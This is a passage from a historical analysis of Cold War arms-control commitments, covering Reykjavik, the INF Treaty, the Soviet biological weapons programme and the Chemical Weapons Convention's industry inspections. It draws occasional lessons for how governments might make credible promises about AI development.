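On Sunday, in a session from 10 a.m. to 1:35 p.m., Gorbachev made a concession on warheads in Asia. According to the National Security Archive record, he accepted 100 Soviet warheads there, 100 American ones on American soil, and none in Europe. Reagan said he agreed. These terms were the core of a treaty on medium-range missiles, but Gorbachev insisted that his proposals be accepted as a package, and the two men made no progress on missile defence and nearly went home at lunchtime.

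Instead they met again from 3:25 to 4:30 and from 5:30 to 6:50, with rival drafts. Both drafts would have held the two countries to the ABM Treaty for ten years and halved their strategic arms by the end of 1991. Over the following five years, the American draft would have eliminated ballistic missiles, while the Soviet draft would have eliminated all strategic arms, including bombers, in which the United States was ahead. As they tried to reconcile the drafts after the break, Reagan said he would be fine with eliminating all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev said they could do that, and Shultz said, "Let's do it."

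### The word "laboratory"

Gorbachev then returned to missile defence. The ABM Treaty banned the testing of space-based defences, but since 1985 Reagan's officials had argued that the ban did not cover devices using new physical principles. The American draft allowed whatever research and testing the treaty permitted, so the officials could still make that argument. Gorbachev wanted to prevent this by confining the work to laboratories. Reagan asked him to drop the word "laboratories" as a personal favour. Gorbachev answered that he would sign in two minutes if Reagan agreed to ban tests in space.

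Reagan and Gorbachev left Reykjavik in 1986 without an agreement, and each had cited critics at home as a reason not to give way on SDI. In the Soviet record, the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks* (1986), Reagan said that nobody could criticise Gorbachev without going to prison, while his own critics would accuse him of breaking his promise on SDI. Gorbachev said that people in Moscow would call him a fool if he let the Americans test in space while both countries disarmed.

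Such pleas can be tactics, so what happened afterwards is better evidence. On 30 October Gorbachev and the Politburo were already discussing when to reveal a softer position, which would allow tests in the air and at ground sites but not in space. Andrei Gromyko, the former foreign minister, considered this a serious concession. The National Security Archive judges that Gorbachev had largely accepted Reagan's formula by then, but too late for a deal. His colleagues had probably left him more room to compromise than he claimed. Reagan's case is harder to judge, because he believed in SDI and might have refused even if he had had no critics. On the flight home Gorbachev told his aides that the president was not completely free to decide, but two days later he told the Politburo that Reagan had a "caveman outlook".

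The restriction might have cost the United States little. It never deployed an SDI weapon in space, and it closed the programme in 1993.

### What the Joint Chiefs had not reviewed

Reagan had offered to abolish nearly two-thirds of America's nuclear forces before the Joint Chiefs of Staff had worked out how to defend the country without them. The Chiefs gave him their first response at a White House meeting on 27 October. Nitze (1986) recorded it for Shultz in *Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President and Secretary of State*. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman, fully supported the deal on medium-range missiles and thought the country could manage the risks of halving strategic arms if it modernised what remained. On giving up all ballistic missiles in ten years, the memorandum records that the Chiefs "cannot advise that we move in that direction".

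Reagan nevertheless followed up the Reykjavik proposals on 3 November by signing a directive that instructed the Chiefs to show how the country could eliminate the missiles by 1996 without increasing risk or spending (Office of the Historian, *National Security Decision Directive 250*, 1986). When he met them on 19 December, the army's chief of staff said his service alone would have to speed up a modernisation programme at a cost of $180 billion. Reagan assured them that he was not "living in a dream world", according to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting*.

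Their finished study concluded that the United States could hold either risk or cost constant, but not both. To hold risk roughly constant, it would need about $139 billion more for bombers, cruise missiles and other nuclear forces, $110 billion for defences and about $140 billion for conventional forces, a total of roughly $390 billion. The whole defence budget was then about $300 billion a year. The defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, called the cost "really quite unachievable". Frank Carlucci, in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, advised Reagan to order no further analysis until the Soviet government showed some interest, and the study went no further.

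The allies reacted in much the same way. Shultz reported that they liked the proposals on medium-range missiles and on halving strategic arms but had problems with abolishing ballistic missiles. The allies relied on the American threat to use nuclear weapons against a larger Soviet army, and Kenneth Adelman, the head of the arms control agency, said that Europeans feared losing that protection. The British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, flew to see Reagan in November and obtained a statement that gave priority to the two proposals the allies liked.

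Both of those proposals eventually became treaties, and the one that the Chiefs and the allies opposed was dropped. Their opposition may not have been the reason, since Gorbachev had also refused to abolish missiles on American terms. Either way, Reagan could have ordered the launch of every missile in the arsenal in a few minutes, but to get rid of them he needed his generals' analysis, his allies' patience and several hundred billion dollars from Congress.

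### The Big Five

Gorbachev had to deal with his generals before he made an offer. *The Big Five* by Savel'yev and Detinov (1995), who both took part in Soviet decision-making on arms negotiations, describes how that process worked from 1969 until the end of the Soviet Union. The Big Five was a Politburo commission that supervised the negotiations. It brought together the heads of the Defence Ministry, the Foreign Ministry, the KGB and the bodies that ran the weapons industry. A lower-level working group of officials from the same agencies, known as the Five, drafted positions. The commission's members then signed a joint note, which the Politburo turned into binding directives for the negotiators.

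The National Security Archive's *Excerpt from Minutes No 187 of CC CPSU Politburo Session* (1990) shows how quickly the last steps could happen. Six men, including the foreign minister, the defence minister and the head of the KGB, signed a note on 15 May 1990. The Politburo approved it the next day, when talks with the American secretary of state, James Baker, opened in Moscow.

Each Soviet agency could therefore act as a veto player, but normally before the other side had heard the proposal. An American president faces many of his veto players after he has signed an agreement. Settling objections first made Soviet offers slower to prepare but safer to rely on, which may be why Gorbachev could offer so much in one morning at Reykjavik.

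Gorbachev also worked to weaken the military's position. According to an assessment published by the National Security Archive, he kept senior officers out of Chernenko's funeral, denied the defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, the full Politburo membership that Sokolov's two predecessors had held, and reportedly told the high command in July 1985 that the party ran the military, not the other way round. By December 1986 he was telling colleagues that the generals were "hissing among themselves" about his disarmament proposals.

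### How the INF Treaty came out of the package

On 26 February 1987 Gorbachev told the Politburo that the negotiations in Geneva were coming to a dead end. The National Security Archive's *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments* (1987) records Gromyko's suggestion that they separate the SS-20s from the rest of the package. Gromyko called this a step backwards, but thought it might win a partial agreement. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had released from internal exile in December, had argued for untying the package at a public forum in Moscow earlier that month. On 28 February Gorbachev announced the change, dropping the condition over which he had let Reykjavik fail.

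Gorbachev made more concessions. In April Shultz came to Moscow and pressed him about the SS-23, a new short-range missile that the Soviet army called the Oka. Its official range was 400 kilometres, below the treaty's planned minimum of 500, but the Americans thought it could fly further, and Gorbachev agreed to destroy it. Akhromeyev later complained that this went beyond anything the general staff had accepted. In July Gorbachev also gave up the 100 warheads in Asia, which made checking easier because any banned missile an inspector found would be a violation, with no need to count the rest.

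In an interview published by the Gorbachev Foundation (2012), Gorbachev described a smoother process, in which the Five reached a consensus in favour of signing and the Politburo confirmed it. Both accounts can be true, because the agencies could approve a treaty containing a concession they had not been asked about. Gorbachev also benefited when Mathias Rust, a West German teenager, flew a light aircraft through Soviet air defences on 28 May 1987 and landed beside Red Square. Gorbachev used the embarrassment to dismiss Sokolov and many other officers, and promoted Dmitry Yazov over more senior generals to replace Sokolov.

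Reagan also depended on an ally he could not command. West Germany owned 72 Pershing 1A missiles, and the United States kept their nuclear warheads. Moscow said that no treaty could leave the missiles in place, and Washington answered that it could not bargain away an ally's weapons. On 26 August Chancellor Helmut Kohl promised to scrap them once the two superpowers had destroyed theirs, although his Bavarian coalition partners objected. Like Kennedy's promise over the Jupiter missiles, Kohl's was not part of the formal agreement, but he made it in public. NATO's foreign ministers had already approved the wider plan that summer, and the State Department's history, *Milestones*, treats getting their approval as the last major obstacle.

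Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. The Senate approved it by 93 votes to 5 on 27 May 1988, and it took effect on 1 June. Reagan's reputation as a hawk presumably helped, as the experiments on hypothetical presidents would suggest. But senators had noticed the dispute over laboratories. Sam Nunn, whose support Carter had needed for SALT II, had studied the 1972 record and concluded that Nixon's officials had presented the strict interpretation of the ABM Treaty to the Senate. The Senate therefore attached a condition to the INF Treaty barring any president from later interpreting it differently from how Reagan's officials had presented it.

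Over the next three years the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles, 846 of them American and 1,846 Soviet. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) says the treaty broke new ground in verification and that the boldest proposals for intrusive inspection came mostly from the Soviet side. American inspectors lived outside a missile factory at Votkinsk in the Urals, while their Soviet counterparts lived outside a plant at Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the Pershing II. The Utah plant belonged to Hercules, a private company whose main customer was the government, so it could hardly refuse inspectors the government had agreed to admit. The case is therefore an encouraging precedent for companies that depend on state contracts, but a weaker one for companies that don't.

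Gorbachev could not recall any dispute over implementation that needed his or Reagan's personal attention. There was at least one unpleasant surprise, though, when East Germany disclosed in 1990 that it had SS-23s, which Moscow had supplied before the treaty was signed. Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria turned out to have some too.

### How far Gorbachev could commit his generals

The INF Treaty is good evidence that Gorbachev could make the army and the weapons industry destroy missiles they wanted to keep. The state owned the factories, and he appointed the generals. Other cases from the same years suggest he had less control. For example, the Soviet Union continued a secret biological weapons programme in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention.

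The treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which 22 countries signed in November 1990, gave the Soviet army a chance to resist more openly. It limited tanks, artillery and other heavy equipment between the Atlantic and the Urals. Before the signing, the army moved tens of thousands of pieces of equipment east of the Urals, which the treaty allowed. It then declared that the equipment of three army divisions now belonged to the navy and did not count, a claim that almost every other signatory rejected. President George H. W. Bush held the treaty back from the Senate until Moscow settled the dispute in June 1991. As far as anyone knows, the generals never refused an order, but they reinterpreted Gorbachev's promise when he was too weak to stop them quickly.

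### Three days without a commander

On 18 August 1991 a delegation of senior officials arrived at Gorbachev's holiday house in the Crimea, where his telephones had just gone dead, and demanded that he hand over power. He refused, and the plotters announced that he was ill. The delegation included Oleg Baklanov, who had run the weapons industry for the party. Two leaders of the plot, Yazov and the KGB head Vladimir Kryuchkov, stayed in Moscow that day. Both had signed the note of May 1990. The plotters' immediate aim was to stop a new treaty between Moscow and the Soviet republics, so arms control was at most one grievance among several. Akhromeyev supported the coup and killed himself when it collapsed.

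Three briefcases gave access to the system through which Soviet leaders could authorise a nuclear strike. Officers near Gorbachev carried one, and Yazov and the chief of the general staff had the others. When the plotters cut Gorbachev's communication lines, his briefcase stopped working, and the officers took it back to Moscow on 19 August. Gorbachev was the lawful head of the chain of command, but he could neither order nor forbid a strike until he returned early on 22 August. Yazov, one of the plotters, still had his own briefcase during that time.

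Nothing happened, apparently because of people below the top leadership. According to later accounts, mostly from Soviet officers, the commanders of the rocket forces, the air force and the navy agreed not to carry out a nuclear order from the plotters. These officers had an interest in remembering it that way. If they are right, the authority to release Soviet nuclear weapons depended for three days on an understanding among three commanders, and a foreign government seeking a promise of restraint would not have known whom to ask.

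### Bush's announcement and Gorbachev's answer

The coup frightened the Bush administration because the Soviet Union had thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, some of them in republics that were about to become independent. Bush wanted Moscow to collect them while it still could, and in early September he asked his advisers for proposals. General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had already suggested getting rid of nuclear artillery shells that year, but the Pentagon's civilian officials had opposed him. Their opposition faded once the president supported the idea.

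Bush announced the first of the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives on television on 27 September 1991. The United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-launched missiles. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines, and immediately take its strategic bombers off alert. Bush challenged Gorbachev to do something similar, but Koch (2018) notes in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-1992* that only the proposals for talks and for a further formal agreement required reciprocity. The most senior leaders of the Soviet Union and America's closest allies learned of the plan by letter and telephone a few hours before the announcement. Bush asked for their reactions but left no time for real consultation.

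Gorbachev answered on 5 October, eight days later. He promised matching steps on artillery shells, short-range missiles and naval weapons, and added others of his own. He said he would cut Soviet strategic warheads to 5,000, below the 6,000 allowed by the START treaty signed that July, and take 503 intercontinental missiles off alert. An American assessment from that month, in The Black Vault's *Gorbachev's Response to the US Nuclear Initiative*, noted that the 503 included some missiles the Soviet Union had already deactivated.

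Bush's 1991 order to withdraw weapons and lower alerts fits the command theory better than any other commitment of the period. He gave the order to his own forces without asking the Senate or NATO, and bomber crews stood down the next day. Such orders fall within ordinary military command, as they did in 1962, but taking bombers off alert comes close to release authority because it changes how soon a president could use them. However, Bush moved quickly because he feared that Soviet command was about to break up, which is nearly the opposite of the theory. His army also had little further use for the nuclear artillery shells it was giving up, because their targets had been in East Germany, which was now part of a NATO member, and Poland, which was no longer an enemy.

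American forces finished withdrawing the weapons within about nine months. Koch reports that the American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, its largest ever cut in so short a time. The Soviet cuts are much less certain. Corin, in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*, describes the promises as political commitments that nobody could verify. Boris Yeltsin, who took over the Russian arsenal when Gorbachev resigned in December, reaffirmed and expanded them in January 1992. By that May, Russia said it had brought all the short-range weapons home from the other republics. Outsiders could not tell how many it then destroyed, because they didn't know how many there had been and no inspectors went to look. In 2004 an American official said publicly that Russia had not entirely kept its word.

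The table counts from the first offer, as before, with two starting points for the INF Treaty.

| Commitment | First offer | Leaders' agreement | Legal force | Completed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty, from Reagan's zero option | 18 November 1981 | 6 years 1 month | 6 years 6 months | 9 years 6 months |
| INF Treaty, from Gorbachev's untying of the package | 28 February 1987 | 283 days | 459 days | 4 years 2 months |
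| Halving of strategic arms (START), from Reykjavik | 11 October 1986 | 4 years 10 months | 8 years 2 months | 15 years 2 months |
| Abolition of ballistic missiles | 12 October 1986 | Never | Never | Never |
| Presidential Nuclear Initiatives | 27 September 1991 | 8 days | Never | American withdrawals about 9 months; Russian destruction unverified |

START cut deployed warheads by less than half in the end, because it counted a bomber full of bombs as a single warhead.

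### Trust, money and institutions

Some political scientists attribute the agreements of these years to the leaders' meetings. Marcus Holmes's *Face-to-Face Diplomacy* (2018) argues that people read each other's intentions much better in person than through documents, partly because the brain simulates what it sees others do. Nicholas Wheeler's *Trusting Enemies* (2018) argues that Reagan and Gorbachev formed a bond that let each stop treating the other's moves as hostile. Keren Yarhi-Milo's *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), which compares how leaders and intelligence agencies judge an adversary, found that Reagan relied on his own impressions of Gorbachev, while the agencies focused on Soviet weapons and were slower to change their minds.

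Her finding is the most useful of the three because it gives a specific prediction, that a president will be ready to deal before his own government is. Reykjavik fits that prediction, but it is harder for Holmes and Wheeler to explain. Reagan told Gorbachev that the two of them had a personal contact that no earlier leaders had enjoyed and asked for a favour on that basis, which Gorbachev did not grant. Georgy Arbatov, an adviser in the Soviet delegation, told Nitze that the American proposals required "an exceptional level of trust". Gorbachev made the decisive concession four months later, in a Politburo meeting rather than in talks with Reagan. A defender of personal diplomacy could reply that Reykjavik had by then convinced him that Reagan meant what he said about abolishing weapons, which is plausible but hard to check.

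The economic explanation starts from the fall in Soviet income, especially after oil prices collapsed in 1986. When Reagan complained at Reykjavik that Moscow was not buying enough American grain, Gorbachev replied that the money had gone to America and Saudi Arabia because oil prices had fallen. Reagan told the Joint Chiefs that the Soviets feared "an arms race which they would lose". The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth have made the fullest case that decline left Soviet leaders little choice. This explains well why Gorbachev wanted to spend less on weapons, but not why he gave up the SS-23, which the army had already paid for, or why Andropov, who had much the same economy, walked out of the talks in 1983. Zubok, in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, considers Gorbachev's personality and reforming ideas at least as important as the external pressures, and points out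 that he had hardly dealt with nuclear weapons before he joined the Politburo. Unlike Khrushchev and Brezhnev, who had been patrons of the weapons industry, he had no obligations to it.

Institutions better explain which agreements the leaders got than why they wanted them. The proposals that survived Reykjavik were those that the Joint Chiefs, the allies and the Soviet agencies could all accept. Personal contact may have mattered more in 1991, when institutions had no time to object, though Bush and Gorbachev exchanged their promises by telephone and did not meet during the nine days of the initiatives.

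## Treaties that had to bind laboratories and private companies, from 1967

Cold War arms agreements mostly limited things that governments owned, and companies were involved as contractors. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 had to cover companies that might act independently. The American telephone company AT&T had paid for a rocket to launch its own satellite, Telstar, in 1962. The Soviet Union wanted to reserve space for governments, while the United States wanted to allow companies too. They compromised by allowing companies and making each government responsible for what its own companies did there.

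Article VI of the *Outer Space Treaty* makes a state internationally responsible for its national activities in space, even when "non-governmental entities" carry them out. It also requires "authorization and continuing supervision" of those entities' activities by the state. The article is stricter than the general rule, under which a state usually answers for a company's conduct only if it directed the company or failed in some duty of its own.

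The article does not bind companies directly, so each state has to set up its own licensing. In December 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses satellites' radio signals, turned down an application from Swarm Technologies, an American start-up, because its four tiny satellites might be too small to track. Swarm launched them on an Indian rocket the next month anyway. The commission later settled with the company for $900,000, but the satellites were already in orbit. A government would be in much the same position if a company published an open-weight model against its orders, because nobody can recall the copies.

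### A promise already broken

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons and requires each member to prohibit them on its own territory. Britain's original draft also covered research and provided for inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions when they negotiated the final text, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014).

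The Soviet biological weapons programme dated from 1928. At the end of 1971, the party's Central Committee approved a huge expansion of it, so Leonid Brezhnev's government had already decided to break the Biological Weapons Convention when it signed a few months later.

Some of the pressure to expand came from scientists. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes Soviet biologists who had fallen behind the West and "played the military card" to get genetic engineering into their institutes. The Defence Ministry was not enthusiastic at first, according to slides published by CISSM (2013), a security studies centre at the University of Maryland.

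Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make civilian drugs and vaccines. Ken Alibek, its deputy chief from 1988 to 1992, describes more than forty sites in *Biohazard*. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, only thirty of the 4,200 staff were cleared to know that the work was offensive. By 1990 the whole programme had tested thirteen agents and ways of delivering them. Its aircraft could reach Europe and China but no part of the United States except Alaska.

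### What Gorbachev knew

Writers who have studied the Soviet papers disagree about Gorbachev's involvement in the illegal germ weapons programme before 1990. Leitenberg cites Politburo documents that discuss "Special Problems", the party's term for germ weapons, from November 1986. He says they prove with "absolute certainty" that Gorbachev knew of the programme. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, draws on the files of Central Committee official Vitaly Katayev and calls Gorbachev's role unclear until May 1990.

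After May 1990 there is much less doubt that Gorbachev knew about the Soviet biological weapons programme. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described its work. On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors, Rodric Braithwaite and Jack Matlock, delivered a joint protest in Moscow. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for the arms industry, wrote to Gorbachev about the programme at Gorbachev's request. Zaikov's account was selective and partly false, and he claimed that the Americans were doing the same thing, but he told Gorbachev that a programme existed.

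Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush discussed the protest privately at Camp David on 2 June. According to the CISSM slides, Gorbachev at first answered such questions by saying he would find out, and later said that the Soviet Union had no such weapons. His foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told James Baker the same on 1 August, using talking points that officials had drafted in Zaikov's office. Shevardnadze alluded to the episode in his memoirs, adding that "lying is always unproductive". Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 on which American and British leaders or officials raised the programme.

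Weakness might explain these denials, though ignorance doesn't. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry proposed telling the West slightly more about the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, which had started near a military laboratory. Yazov, the defence minister, objected that this would contradict everything Moscow had said, and the Foreign Ministry backed down within a day. The CISSM slides name only four men who knew everything: Gorbachev, Zaikov and two leaders of the later coup, Yazov and Kryuchkov.

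The best evidence of how much control Gorbachev had is how slowly the Defence Ministry and Biopreparat carried out a Politburo order. The Politburo expected a treaty on chemical weapons to bring foreign inspectors, so it set a schedule of about eighteen months for destroying the germ stockpiles and the machines that filled bomblets with germs. The two organisations obtained one extension after another, into 1990.

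But the timetable covered only part of the programme. Leitenberg says the plan was to destroy the stocks and keep the rest, and advanced research continued. According to the abstract of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's *The Soviet biological weapons program* (2012), Gorbachev "tried to end the program", but the timetable supports only the claim that he tried to remove the weapons before anyone came to inspect. If he never told the laboratories to stop, their continued work is not evidence that he couldn't have stopped them. He may have judged that he could not risk the fight. By late 1990 he was relying on the army and the KGB while the Baltic republics were trying to leave the Soviet Union. Washington and London kept their complaints quiet partly to avoid weakening him further.

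### Yeltsin's decree

Boris Yeltsin was more open about the programme, up to a point. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Germ Lab Caused Epidemic in '79* (1992) reports a May 1992 interview in which he said that military research had caused the Sverdlovsk epidemic, which killed scores of people while he was party chief there. He claimed that Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, had told the defence minister to close the facilities, and that the work had simply moved elsewhere. If true, the story shows the military evading an instruction from a very senior official. However, Yeltsin had his own long silence to explain, and Andropov had no formal authority over the defence minister.

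On 11 April 1992 Yeltsin decreed that any biological programme that broke the convention was illegal. By that summer American officials suspected that he did not fully control Russia's programme and that officers were hiding parts of it, the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Concerned as Russia Balks on Germ Vow* reported. On 24 August the British foreign secretary and the American secretary of state wrote privately to their Russian counterpart that they were "very concerned", according to The Spectator (1993).

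The United States, Britain and Russia reached an agreement in Moscow in September. In its text, reproduced in the State Department's *US, UK, Russia to Extend Cooperation in BW Control* (1992), Russia said it had ended offensive research, halved the staff of military biological programmes and cut research funding by 30%. The agreement allowed foreign experts to visit any non-military site at any time. Visits to military laboratories would be reciprocal, and the governments left the details to a working group. Russian negotiators then demanded agreed definitions before any such visit, and access to American military medical laboratories abroad. The talks ended in 1996. Leitenberg wrote in 2014 that the Russian Defence Ministry's three main laboratories were still closed to outsiders.

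Yeltsin had given the order that Gorbachev apparently had not. But Leitenberg reports that Yeltsin never kept his promise to dismiss the officials who had run the programme, and describes him as inept and uninterested. It therefore seems more likely that Yeltsin stopped trying than that his subordinates overpowered him. American statements up to 1995 nevertheless suggested that he was willing but obstructed, which let him avoid much of the blame.

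The Soviet state owned all these laboratories and appointed their directors, so taking over AI companies may not be enough to make a government's promises about AI believable. Gorbachev and many of the same officials did carry out the INF Treaty, but missiles are easier to count than germs, and that treaty had inspectors.

### The companies that wanted a ban

American chemical companies once opposed arms control. In the 1920s they helped persuade the Senate not to approve the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of poison gas in war. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, traces how their position changed. They learned from the public outcry over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange in Vietnam that military work could ruin their reputation. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members owned more than 90% of American production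 capacity, began supporting a worldwide ban on chemical weapons in 1978. Its members no longer made these weapons, and they wanted to help write the treaty rather than be handed a finished one by diplomats. They also thought opposing a ban would look terrible.

Some companies went beyond lobbying. In 1990 the US Army needed thionyl chloride, an industrial chemical, to make a new kind of nerve gas shell, and the American manufacturers refused to sell it. The United States agreed with the Soviet Union that year to stop producing chemical weapons, for several reasons of its own. The refusal shows that companies can obstruct a president who wants to build a weapon, not only one who wants to limit it.

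In September 1989 about 400 delegates met in Canberra, including diplomats from the chemical weapons treaty talks in Geneva and representatives of companies with about 95% of the world's chemical production capacity. Industry experts then met regularly in Geneva and helped write the procedures for inspecting commercial plants. The draft treaty concentrated inspections on plants that made certain listed chemicals, and most of those plants were in Western countries. In June 1991 the companies proposed random inspections as well, at any plant capable of making chemical weapons, because they wanted their foreign competitors to share the burden. The American government liked the idea until it realised that the inspections would expose some sensitive military sites, and its negotiators then got the coverage narrowed.

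### Declarations and inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans every toxic chemical intended as a weapon, including ones nobody has invented yet. For routine checks, it sorts industrial chemicals into lists called schedules by how close they are to a weapon and how much ordinary industry uses them. Thiodiglycol, a solvent in ballpoint pen ink, is on Schedule 2 because one chemical step turns it into mustard gas.

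A company that handles more than a set threshold reports the amount to its own government, which passes the figures to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. The organisation's inspectors may then visit plants above a second, usually higher, threshold. The rules below come from the Office of Technology Assessment.

| Type of chemical | Annual amount to report | Annual amount for inspection | Notice | Length of visit |
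|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons and their last-stage ingredients | 100 grams | 10 kilograms | 24 hours | Set by an agreement for each plant |
| Schedule 2: other possible weapons and key ingredients | 1 kilogram to 1 tonne | 10 kilograms to 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3: old weapons and ingredients with large commercial uses | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
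| Other organic chemicals | 30 or 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

Companies worried most that foreign inspectors would steal their trade secrets. Managers can cover sensitive equipment, and governments can negotiate an agreement on what inspectors may see at a particular plant. The association's president, Fred Webber, told senators that his industry had helped draft the inspection rules and had repeatedly given them "live-fire tests", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry, business support CWC*.

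### Seven years to the first factory visit

In a joint statement on 17 June 1992, Presidents Bush and Yeltsin called for the text of the Chemical Weapons Convention to be ready by the end of August (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1992). Negotiators finished it on 3 September. The United States and 129 other countries signed in January 1993 (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, *U.S. Capability to Monitor Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention*, 1994). The leaders' push probably helped, though by then the negotiations had lasted more than twenty years.

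The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that for the Chemical Weapons Convention to take effect on schedule, Congress would have to approve both the treaty and a law to carry it out by July 1994. Congress did neither in time. Senator Jesse Helms, an opponent who became chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee in 1995, held the treaty up. In September 1996 its supporters withdrew it from a vote because they lacked the support to pass it. Late that year Hungary became the sixty-fifth country to ratify, so the treaty would take effect 180 days later with or without the United States, according to the Denver Journal of International Law & Policy.

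The deadline gave companies a commercial argument for joining, because the treaty would restrict trade in some chemicals with countries that stayed out. Webber wrote that his industry exported $60 billion a year and stood to lose "hundreds of millions" in sales (Federation of American Scientists, *Business backs the CWC*). One executive remarked that senators always seemed surprised that the chemical industry supported the treaty (Remillard, 1997, *U.S. Chemical Executive Backs Chemical Weapons Convention*). But at an April 1997 Senate hearing, the head of the United States Business and Industrial Council and the owner of a California manufacturing firm argued that the rules would burden companies like theirs (*Chemical Weapons Convention*).

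The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, seven more than needed and five days before the deadline, but American companies still had no duties under it.

| Step in the United States | Date | Time since signature |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | 13 January 1993 | – |
| Senate approval | 24 April 1997 | 4 years 3 months |
| Treaty in force | 29 April 1997 | 4 years 3 months |
| Implementing act | 21 October 1998 | 5 years 9 months |
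| Commerce Department regulations | 30 December 1999 | 6 years 11 months |
| First inspection of a commercial plant | May 2000 | About 7 years 4 months |

Inspectors first visited a private American plant sixteen years after Bush, as vice president, presented the draft treaty in Geneva in April 1984. The treaty gave members thirty days after it took effect to declare their industrial plants. The United States was nearly three years late, and in the meantime inspectors were visiting companies in other countries.

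The 1998 act also lets the president refuse an inspection that he thinks might threaten national security, a right the treaty did not give him. It bars inspectors from taking samples out of the country for analysis. If a company objects to a visit, officials need a warrant. A company that refuses to let inspectors in faces a civil penalty, originally up to $25,000.

Other governments were faster. China's State Council, its cabinet, issued regulations on controlled chemicals in December 1995, less than three years after China signed the treaty and before it ratified. The religious cult Aum Shinrikyo killed commuters with the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo underground on 20 March 1995, and Japan had an implementing law by 5 April. Fear shortened the process, as it had in October 1962. In the United States the largest chemical companies wanted the treaty, so senators and officials caused most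 of the delay. A president who needed to change an unwilling industry's behaviour could expect to wait at least as long under the same procedure, unless an emergency hurried Congress.

### Why companies needed a statute

As the Office of Technology Assessment explained in 1993, the convention binds governments, not companies or individuals, so each member has to pass a law to reach its own firms. Under American law, courts can enforce some treaties directly, and these are called "self-executing". For example, passengers can sue an airline under the Montreal Convention on international flights. Many treaties are not self-executing, and neither are most of the obligations in arms agreements.

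In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court accepted that the United States had an international duty to obey a ruling of the International Court of Justice. But it held that only Congress, and not the president by himself, could turn that duty into law that American courts had to apply. Texas had sentenced José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, to death for murder without telling him, as a treaty required, that he could contact his consulate. In 2004 the international court ruled that the United States must reconsider his case and those of fifty other Mexicans, and President George W. Bush then instructed state courts to comply. Texas refused, the Supreme Court sided with it by six votes to three, and Texas executed Medellín in August 2008.

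The reasoning in the case also applies to companies, although the case did not concern them. If a president made a non-self-executing agreement with Beijing that American laboratories would stop training a certain kind of model, the promise alone would give him no power over the laboratories. He would need a statute, new or existing, that covered what he wanted to do.

*Bond v. United States* (2014) concerned the chemical weapons act. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, spread irritating chemicals on a doorknob, a car and a letterbox belonging to a friend who was pregnant by Bond's husband. The friend burned her thumb, and federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon. The act's literal wording supported the charge, but all nine justices rejected the conviction. Six held that Congress had not made it clear enough that the act was meant to cover ordinary local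 crimes, which the states normally prosecute. They left open whether a treaty lets Congress pass laws that would otherwise be beyond its powers.

Bond's case therefore shows the need for careful drafting more than it prevents Congress from controlling AI companies. A firm that trains models and sells them across the country engages in interstate commerce, which Congress can regulate without a treaty. But judges may read a vague implementing law narrowly, and a company that wants to keep training can pay good lawyers to argue for that reading.

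Countries can take years to pass the laws that implement even a widely supported treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975, but Congress did not make it a crime for private Americans to develop germ weapons until 1990.

### The biological protocol of 2001

Countries began negotiating in 1995 to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin urged them on in their *Joint Statement on a Protocol to the Convention* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1998). By spring 2001 the chairman had a nearly complete text, which would have required governments to declare certain laboratories and accept visits to them. On 25 July the new Bush administration rejected it and said it would not support a revised version either.

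The American ambassador, Donald Mahley, objected that the protocol would not catch cheats, because germ weapons need so little space and equipment, and that visits would endanger national security and companies' confidential information. The main association of American drug makers had argued for years against routine visits and wanted inspectors to come only when there was a specific accusation.

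The same association and its biotechnology counterpart had supported the chemical treaty in 1997 (the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*), so these companies did not oppose all inspections. A chemical plant can usually let a visitor confirm that it makes paint rather than nerve gas without revealing its best ideas. But a drug company's valuable secret may be the microbe in the tank, which is what an inspector would want to sample.

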